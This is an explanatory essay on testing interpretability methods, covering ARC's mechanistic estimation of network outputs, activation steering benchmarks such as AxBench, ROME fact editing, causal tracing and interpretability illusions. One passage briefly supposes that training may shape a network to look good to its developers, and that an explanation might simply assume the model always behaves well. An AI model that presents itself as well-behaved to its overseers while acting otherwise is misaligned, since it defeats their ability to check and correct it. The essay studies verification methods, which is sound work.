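ARC then built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 per cent of the time. This is impressive by Lillicrap and Kording's standard of writing a network directly as code. But the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16, so they cannot work in exactly the same way. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC could not untangle. The descriptions of the first five neurons are also approximate, and ARC did not work out how the errors accumulate. It therefore had no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

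Other interpretability researchers might have reported those five neurons as a success. ARC's test shows how much they leave unexplained, because a partial description doesn't produce the required estimate. ARC invited others to find a method that matches sampling on this network and said it would consider this a major breakthrough.

One commenter fitted the activations of four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, but the commenter had not examined ten of the neurons and called the account far from complete. Keane found that the network's accuracy rises to 100 per cent when every input except the two largest is set to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. Keane also noticed that once we know which neurons are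 at zero at each step, the rest of the computation is linear and much easier to analyse. Neither commenter produced a mechanistic estimate, which would have required deducing these patterns from the weights instead of observing them in the activations.

### Networks before training

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a May 2026 result on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of successive layers of neurons like those in the cat-and-dog classifier. The weights are random, as they are at the start of training, and the task is to estimate the average output over random inputs.

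The method extends the calculation for a single neuron. After the first layer, the activations no longer follow a bell curve, and they are correlated with one another. The method therefore tracks summary statistics called cumulants, which include averages, variances, pairwise correlations and more complicated relationships. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input.

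For networks of a fixed depth with n neurons per layer, this method is about n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy, within a certain range of error tolerances. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. For rare events with probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N, it sometimes achieved a relative error below 30 per cent using about as much computation as N samples, which would usually not include a single such event.

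Depth is the main weakness, and ARC started a public contest to find better methods. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allows any approach but strongly predicts that the best possible one will be mechanistic. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, found that refined forms of sampling did best. The gain from ARC's method, when it tracked relationships among up to three neurons, fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. One entrant improved the method considerably, but its error was still about eight times that of a method that ran the network on carefully spaced inputs. Some of the best published entries used a mechanistic estimate for an early layer to correct the results of sampling.

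The survey covers only entrants who described their methods, and many entrants with better scores did not describe theirs. The result also depends on the network's width and depth. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, by another participant, reports that sampling overtakes a basic mechanistic method before 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, at around 32 layers in networks 256 wide, and at 48 or more in networks 1,024 wide. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced the second phase, which used wider and shallower networks (1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep) and closed to entries in October 2026.

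The first phase is evidence against ARC's prediction for deep networks of this width, but it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle. That principle is hard to falsify because it is the claim that a good mechanistic method exists, and failing to find one is little evidence that none does. Each success or failure on a particular kind of network is still a clear result.

Trained networks are harder for another reason. In a random network, the simplest statistics matter most, so an algorithm can ignore the rest. But training can make a few complicated relationships among many neurons very important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the May result, suggests that finding them will probably require a record of the training as well as the final weights.

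Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. Someone could in principle scramble a neural network this way, and full access to its weights would then not help to estimate its behaviour. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as it forms during training.

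Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, describes the plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be true, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

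### Explanations that nobody can read

Neyman and colleagues accept that people may not understand ARC's explanations even if ARC succeeds. They expect trained networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for a person to grasp in full. The explanation would be in a formal language, and it might be as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would read it and produce the estimate. They contrast this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers want. ARC says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

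Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability*, take the more common view that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. Lillicrap and Kording would presumably say that ARC's approach leaves researchers with two unreadable objects, the network and its explanation, instead of one. A person could not use such an explanation to see why the network prefers "cat" to "dog", or to guess which photographs will confuse it.

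Unlike the weights alone, the explanation combined with an estimator would still show how often the network behaves in a certain way across a range of inputs that nobody has run. An engineer who needs to know whether a failure occurs once in a million cases or once in a trillion may not mind that the reasons are unreadable. ARC's aim seems best described as a strong form of prediction, based on a complete description. Whether this amounts to understanding seems to depend on whether understanding has to belong to a person.

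*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, raises a more practical objection. Some of what a language model does has no deeper explanation. For example, it writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words occur together in its training data. An explanation has to assume such facts. But if that is allowed, an explanation might also assume that the model always behaves well when asked to, which is what it ought to explain.

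According to a 2026 reply from inside ARC, everything that the network computes needs an explanation, and only facts about its inputs can be taken as given, preferably simple ones. It is a simple fact about text that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* makes a similar distinction. Nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it for help with homework or advice about relationships, so ARC is willing to learn that from samples. Training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, but nothing has shaped its users' questions for that purpose. ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan, which will matter for any model that learns from real data.

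## Testing understanding by steering and editing

An engineer who wants a chatbot to sound more cheerful needs to know what to change in the network, and an exact estimate of how often it sounds gloomy is little help. A control test checks whether an account of the network tells the engineer what to change. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that someone understands how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. The control has to come from that knowledge, and many ways of controlling a network don't require any knowledge of its mechanisms.

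### Steering step by step

Suppose an engineer wants a language model to write more cheerful restaurant reviews. Steering takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer. Researchers usually try several on practice questions and keep the one where steering works best.
2. Obtain a direction in that layer's activation space that goes with cheerful text.
3. Add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes.
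4. Measure how the text changes at several strengths.

The third step is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, v is the direction, and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the other way, towards gloom.

The simplest way to obtain v is to run the model on cheerful and gloomy examples and subtract the average gloomy activations from the average cheerful ones. If a layer had only two neurons, with average activations of (4, 1) on cheerful text and (1, 1) on gloomy text, v would be (3, 0). With α = 0.5, activations of (2, 1) would become (3.5, 1). A second option is to train a probe to tell cheerful activations from gloomy ones and use its weights as the direction. A third is to find an SAE feature labelled "cheerful" and use the direction the SAE assigns to it. This needs no new examples, but it relies on the label being right.

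### Editing one fact

An engineer can make a lasting change by editing the weights instead. A well-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME treats part of a layer as a store of facts that maps a "key" (the activations for a subject) to a "value" (the activations that carry the model's stored information about that subject).

To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an engineer records the key k for "Eiffel Tower" at one layer. The engineer then searches for a value t that would make the model answer "Rome", and changes the weights W just enough for k to produce t. (Researchers disagree about whether finding where a model stores a fact helps to choose the layer.) A simplified version of the change is

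W′ = W + (t − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where kᵀk is the sum of the squares of the numbers in k.

Suppose each key has two numbers and the layer has a single output, which measures how strongly the layer pushes the model towards "Rome". The weights are (0.2, 0.4) and the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 2), so the push is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The engineer wants a push of 6. The formula adds (6 − 1)/5 × (1, 2) = (1, 2) to the weights, which become (1.2, 2.4).

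| Subject | Key | Push towards "Rome" before | Push after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 2) | 1 | 6 |
| Louvre | (1, 1) | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Great Wall of China | (2, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The edit leaves the Great Wall's stored location unchanged because its key has nothing in common with the Eiffel Tower's. The Louvre's key is similar to the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit also shifts the Louvre's stored location partway towards Rome. The full version of ROME uses statistics about other keys to limit these unintended changes.

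### What to score

A single success says little about either method. A control test should score at least five things:

- The intended change. The reviews should become more cheerful, and the model should place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.
- Reliability across inputs. The edit should also work for "Which city would you visit to climb the Eiffel Tower?", and the steering should work for cafés as well as restaurants.
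- Side effects. The Louvre should stay in Paris, and the model should be as good at arithmetic as before.
- Fluency. A model that writes "wonderful wonderful wonderful" is cheerful but useless.
- Whether anyone predicted the size of the effect beforehand. Without a prediction, the experimenter can try many settings and report the best.

Researchers now test the first four much more thoroughly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, a set of tests with 15 measures, including mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and how well steering carries over to other languages. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) uses the same settings throughout to test control, preserved ability and robustness under stress. But none of SteerScope's measures compares an effect with a forecast, and the forecast matters most for understanding.

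### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the first large comparison between steering and ordinary ways of controlling a model. They steered two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published labels of SAE features.

The methods that needed training had 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. In the test, the model had to answer everyday instructions while working the concept into its replies. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions per concept. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it.

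Another language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A reply that is full of the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore earns nothing.

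| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.098 |

To test prompting, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction about the concept, then placed it before the user's request. Prompting beat every other method, and fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) came next. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning, although it trains a small change to the activations instead of the weights. Among the steering methods, only their own ReFT-r1 came close. It trains a direction both to detect the concept and to produce it.

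SAE features did worse than a plain difference of averages, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels. Wu and colleagues partly blame those automatically generated labels, which often describe single words instead of broader ideas. Huang and colleagues found similar errors in GPT-4's descriptions of neurons.

AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in a passage. A method's detection score was the chance that it rated a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes scored 0.940, about as high as any method, but were among the worst at steering. A direction can therefore be very good for detecting a concept but poor for producing it. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

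For every method with an adjustable strength, stronger steering made replies less relevant to the instruction. An engineer can nearly always make the concept more prominent in the replies by accepting worse answers.

### Later results on the same benchmark

SAEs scored low partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the scores in the larger model by selecting features for their effect on the output. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features with the tags that users had put on posts in online forums about subjects such as cooking, sports and law. With these labels, SAE steering did about as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also found replies that matched the label but received a concept rating of zero, so some of the low scores may be the judge's mistakes.

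Better training helped more. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, a training method that learns from preferences between responses, and narrowed the gap with prompting in four sizes of Gemma. By 2026, some steering methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench's own score. These are the results for layer 20:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
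| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Direction trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

A-PSR comes from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), which found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same push at every word, while A-PSR learns how hard to push at each word, in every layer. Its advantage over prompting came from expressing the concept more fully, but in the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant.

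*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced FLAS, in which a trained network needs only a description of a concept to move the model's activations in several small steps. On concepts absent from its training, FLAS scored 1.015 in the smaller model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. In the larger model, its lead was small, 1.113 to 1.091.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and found that any form of activation steering that expressed the concept better than prompting also did more damage. In the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2 but caused an average loss of 0.12 across eleven side-effect measures, each rescaled to a common range. In other languages, the steered concept usually still appeared, but relevance fell more than in English for 11 of 13 methods in the smaller model.

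Large relative gains also need careful interpretation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports an average improvement of 404 per cent over unsteered models, about twice that of the next-best method. The scale ends at 2, so a rise that large is possible only from a very low starting score. When the researchers counted only results above a minimum score for fluency and relevance, gains fell sharply once the minimum passed 1.2, and the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most.

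### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering that works on average can still do the opposite of what the engineer intended on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure the effect of steering on each input separately. They tested two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personality and opinions. Each question had two answers, one of which showed the target trait. They steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded the logit of the answer showing the trait minus the logit of the other. They then fitted a line to this difference against steering strength and called its slope the input's "steerability". If the slope is negative, the vector pushes the model away from the trait on that input.

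Suppose half the questions have a steerability of 1.0 and the other half −0.4. The average of 0.3 looks like a modest success, but the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on half the questions. Tan and colleagues found something close to this in several of their datasets, where almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way.

Some of the variation had nothing to do with the trait. In some sets the model was easier to steer when the target answer was labelled "A", and in others when it was labelled "B", so a vector meant for a personality trait may partly represent the answer's letter. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels when they made the vectors.

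More encouragingly, vectors that worked well with one prompt usually worked with others too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in one model and 0.69 in the other. The same sets of questions also tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models. But steering carried over less well when the new prompt made the model behave differently even without steering. That is a limitation because engineers mostly want to steer models towards things they don't already do.

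Since then, researchers have looked for ways to predict when steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is more likely to succeed when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples form clearly separate clusters. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict the second finding, since the size of the gap between positive and negative activations did not predict success across 50 behaviours. Both could be right, because two clusters can be far apart on average and still overlap if each is widely spread.

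In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) made the tests stricter. Raj studied seven behaviours, including flattery and a preference for immediate rewards, in four models. For each behaviour, Raj used one set of questions to make the vector and another to choose the layer. Raj then chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without reducing accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by more than a fixed amount, and tested these final settings on new questions.

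The changes in behaviour on new questions correlated strongly with those on the earlier questions (rank correlation 0.945). Preserving the models' abilities was harder. When the allowed loss in ability was one percentage point, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings passed both the behaviour and the ability tests on new questions. The share rose to 72.7 per cent when the allowed loss was three points, and to 76.8 per cent when it was five.

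The one-point figure may overstate the harm. To pass, a setting had to keep the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy within the budget on every test. If steering corrected 2 per cent of 1,500 answers and made another 2 per cent wrong, accuracy would stay the same, but the interval would still reach about one point below zero. But some settings that passed did worse on abilities outside the three tests, or had uneven effects when the model wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers.

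### Control without an account of the mechanism

Even perfectly reliable control would not show that anyone understands the network. People control language models with prompts every day without knowing what happens inside them, and fine-tuning needs only examples and a training program. These two approaches took the top places on AxBench in 2025, so its ranking does not measure understanding.

The same is true of newer steering methods. FLAS steers Gemma-2-2B with a second network of 97.6 million trained weights. Jin and colleagues found that the paths along which it moves activations are curved and differ from word to word, which suggests that moving every activation along the same straight line is too simple. But the extra control came from training the second network, which researchers would also have to explain.

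Jørgensen and Hansen point out that steering has trouble beating prompting because developers train chat models to follow instructions. They describe steering with SAE features as controlled damage, which has limited use in a product but can help researchers confirm that a feature's label is right. On this view, a steering method that loses to prompting may still be evidence about a mechanism, depending on whether a different intervention of the same size would have worked just as well.

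Steering experiments can use random directions as a control, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model and may happen to change the behaviour being measured. A researcher can use a random vector of the same length or, as Yang and colleagues did, shuffle which examples count as positive and negative before taking the difference of averages. Shuffling keeps everything except the information about the concept. Raj used both kinds of control, along with a third that matched how much the steering disturbed unrelated outputs, and the real vectors did much better than all three.

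*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows why testing one model is not enough. It compared vectors that represent a task with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.824 on the paper's scale, while none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the vector for the target task scored 0.544, which was above a random vector's 0.175 but below the scores of three structured vectors that did not represent the target task (0.612 to 0.665). A random vector is therefore a weak comparison, because a vector that outperforms it may still not be specific to the concept.

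The same researchers also kept the task fixed but changed which label stood for which answer. Unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them. Part of the effect stayed attached to the old label, so the vector was partly pushing the model towards a particular word.

Beating every control would still leave the direction uncertain. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two activations. Adding (1, 1) or (2, 0) then has exactly the same effect, so no behavioural test can show which of them represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. If J is the table of numbers that converts small changes in activations into changes in output, and u is a direction for which Ju = 0, then

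J(v + u) = Jv

so v and v + u steer identically. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on formality, politeness, sentiment and two other traits. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector made almost no difference. In one model, two sentiment vectors made by different methods pointed in nearly opposite directions (their cosine similarity was −0.54, where −1 means exactly opposite), yet the resulting texts had similar sentiment.

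These results have limits. J differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction that does nothing on one prompt may matter on another. The random additions had a length of 1, which is a small disturbance if the steering vector is much longer. Two vectors that both do very little will produce similar texts, so the comparison is informative only where each clearly changes the output. Even so, successful steering shows only that a direction has an effect, and the network may not use that direction itself.

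Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements support this. Common single-layer methods lead the model to a similar answer, but at the layer where they add the vector, they leave the activations further from those a prompt would produce than no steering does. A-PSR, when trained to copy the effects of prompts on activations, was better both at copying them and at steering. But for instructions about format, training on the output alone often gave better control than training on the activations.

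### Effects predicted in advance

A defender of the inference from control to understanding can reply that some kinds of control are harder to achieve by luck than others. An arbitrary vector might happen to make reviews more cheerful, but it is much less likely to do so by the predicted amount at each of several strengths, make them gloomier when reversed, and leave their subject and length unchanged. If an arbitrary vector had an even chance of moving each of eight unrelated behaviours in the predicted direction, its chance of getting all eight right would be 1 in 256. Correctly predicting the sizes of the changes as well would make luck an even less likely explanation.

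This reply is sound, but much depends on where the prediction comes from. Raj's vectors had graded effects that carried over to new questions, and the earlier results predicted the later ones well. That prediction came from trying the same vectors on similar questions, which an engineer could do without any idea of how the model works, so its success is evidence of reliable control.

The invented cat-and-dog classifier can illustrate a better test. Suppose a researcher works out from the weights that the ear neuron adds twice its activation to the "cat" score and affects nothing else. Lowering the neuron's activation by 0.5 should then lower the "cat" score by exactly 1. Among the pointed-eared dogs that the network mistakes for cats, those whose "cat" score leads by less than 1 should change to "dog", and the rest should stay "cat". Unlike an engineer working by trial and error, the researcher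 can list the photographs in each group before changing the neuron, provided that its activation is at least 0.5 in all of them.

Predictions from the internal structure of language models are still weak. Raj tested whether the angle between two steering vectors predicts how much steering one behaviour will change another. An accurate relationship would let researchers predict side effects before steering, but the one Raj found was modest, though statistically significant. Yang and colleagues found another sign that side effects have some structure. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain, which general disturbance would not explain. They found this effect by measuring it, and nobody had a theory that predicted it.

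### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, in a paper called *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title were true in its ordinary sense, anyone who controlled a network well would have to have a model of it, so good control would seem to be enough to show understanding.

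Their proof concerns something simpler. A system can be in various states, a regulator responds to each state with an action, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. A thermostat might respond to cold weather by heating a house, to mild weather by doing nothing and to hot weather by cooling it, so that the house is always at 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible. They measure this by entropy, the average surprise in bits:

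H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

where p is the probability of each outcome. If the house is always at 20 degrees, H is zero.

Suppose that the best possible regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two different actions. If the actions lead to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common, so it was not the best possible. If they lead to the same outcome, one of the actions is unnecessary. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to a given state with the same action, which means that its action is a function of the system's state.

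In the theorem, "model" means only this function. A person who follows the instructions "heat when it is cold, switch off when it is mild, cool when it is hot" has such a model without knowing anything about heat. The function can even be constant. If a house is so well insulated that a heater on its lowest setting keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather, the simplest of the best regulators leaves the heater on that setting, and its behaviour carries no information about the weather. A good regulator doesn't have to achieve anything desirable either, since the temperature of a house that is always at 5 degrees also has zero entropy.

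Ordinary steering is a constant response of this kind, because it adds the same vector regardless of the prompt. The theorem also covers only the best possible regulators, while the highest score in the AxBench results above is 1.185 out of 2. Even if a steering rule did contain a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, an engineer could have found the rule without knowing that model.

In 2021, John Wentworth proposed a version of the theorem that comes closer to the slogan. The regulator observes the system, stores a limited summary and is only then given one of many possible goals. If the goals are varied enough, the best summary must keep all the relevant information about the system's state. A control test for neural networks could borrow this design. Researchers would study a model and write down their account of it. Someone else would then choose which changes they must make to the model,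 from a list too varied for them to have practised every one.

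## Studies in which the tests give different verdicts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found almost no relationship between the layers where a technique called causal tracing locates a fact and the layers where editing works best. The designers of the editing method ROME had used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, on the idea that the best place to change a fact should be where the network stores it.

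### Locating a fact and editing it

Causal tracing starts with a prompt that a model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the input for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

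tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one of nine layers at a time. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

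These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for any measure to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

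Tracing was most informative when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, which is the situation tracing creates. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, while the success of an edit depends on where a change can alter the model's answer. A language model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer may be able to override what the others contribute.

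Tracing did help with control when its results were averaged over many facts. The averages pointed to the last word of the subject ("Needle"), and ROME works better on average when it targets that word than when it targets others. The description was therefore useful for choosing a general method, but its details about each fact did not improve the edit to that fact. The evidence comes from short English prompts and two fairly small models, so larger models might behave differently.

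### Features that detect and features that produce

SAE features steered poorly on AxBench even though their labels matched the concepts. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov trace part of the problem to a difference between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. They scored each feature on both.

They first listed the 20 tokens that a feature would promote most if its direction acted straight on the model's output. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that also appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strongly boosted the feature. They then took the highest-ranked token from the list and calculated

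P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature boosted minus P without it. If boosting a feature made "hair" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8, the score would be about 0.8.

A feature in layer 8 of one of the Gemma models activated on the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

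Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while the last third showed the opposite pattern. The few features that scored highly on both tended to promote words that often follow the expected word. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write about "lenses".

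Selecting features by output score improved steering even among features from later layers, so the choice of layer does not fully explain the improvement. Keeping only the top-scoring of these later-layer features raised the average number of listed tokens in a short generated text from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping a random selection of the same size made no significant difference.

On AxBench, the gains depend on the comparison. The table shows scores for Gemma-2-9B, on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2.

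| SAE features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new study's own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only those with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Scores nearly tripled only relative to AxBench's published results. The new study's run scored higher than those results even without a filter, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the language model that judged the replies was inconsistent. Compared with that unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and by 21 per cent at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, and filtering does not help an engineer who needs one of those concepts.

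The labels were more incomplete than false. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) later found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best strategy for steering. An SAE may split one concept among several features, and features whose directions resembled a probe's direction for the concept tended to steer about equally well.

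### Control through a dormant pathway

A successful intervention can also make a false description look true. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a tiny network that returns whatever number it receives. For an input x, its three hidden neurons have activations of x, 0 and x. The output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Neuron 1 holds the input but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero in normal use. In normal use, neuron 3 alone determines the output.

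Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in the sum of neurons 1 and 2 from a run on the input 5, while keeping their difference at 1. The sum rises from 1 to 5, so the neurons' activations become 3 and 2.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 with the sum from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

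The output is now 5, as it would be if the researcher had patched neuron 3. The patch produced this output by using the information in the disconnected neuron to switch on the dormant one, so the result does not show that the network stores its input in the sum of neurons 1 and 2. The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues described in 2026 arise in a similar way.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. The circuit study by Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the ordinary neurons in layer 8. Using distributed alignment search, Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in those neurons' activations that seemed to carry the position of the repeated name. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

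The researchers patched each direction and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A result above 100 per cent means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. They then removed the part of each direction that should have no effect on the answer and patched again. For the neurons, this was the part with no connection to the layer's output, and for the residual stream, the part that the name mover heads cannot read.

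| What the researchers patched | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminates most of the effect of the direction in the neurons, but little of the effect of the one in the residual stream. Patching all of the neurons slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the search's success in the original layer is poor evidence about what the layer learned.

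The same mechanism may explain why ROME works in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as changing activations along a single direction. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated almost all of its effect. An edit can thus create a new pathway to the false answer in a layer that never stored the true one. The edit's success is enough for an engineer who only wants to change the answer, but it does not show that the fact was stored in that layer.

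### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the effects Makelov et al. describe as facts about how networks spread information across neurons. They also argue that the test for illusions can rule out a direction that everyone accepts.

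Their example is neuron 3 in the tiny network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from 5 into 1 along the second vector alone raises the output only to 1.8. Neuron 3 therefore keeps 20 per cent of its effect and would count as an illusion.

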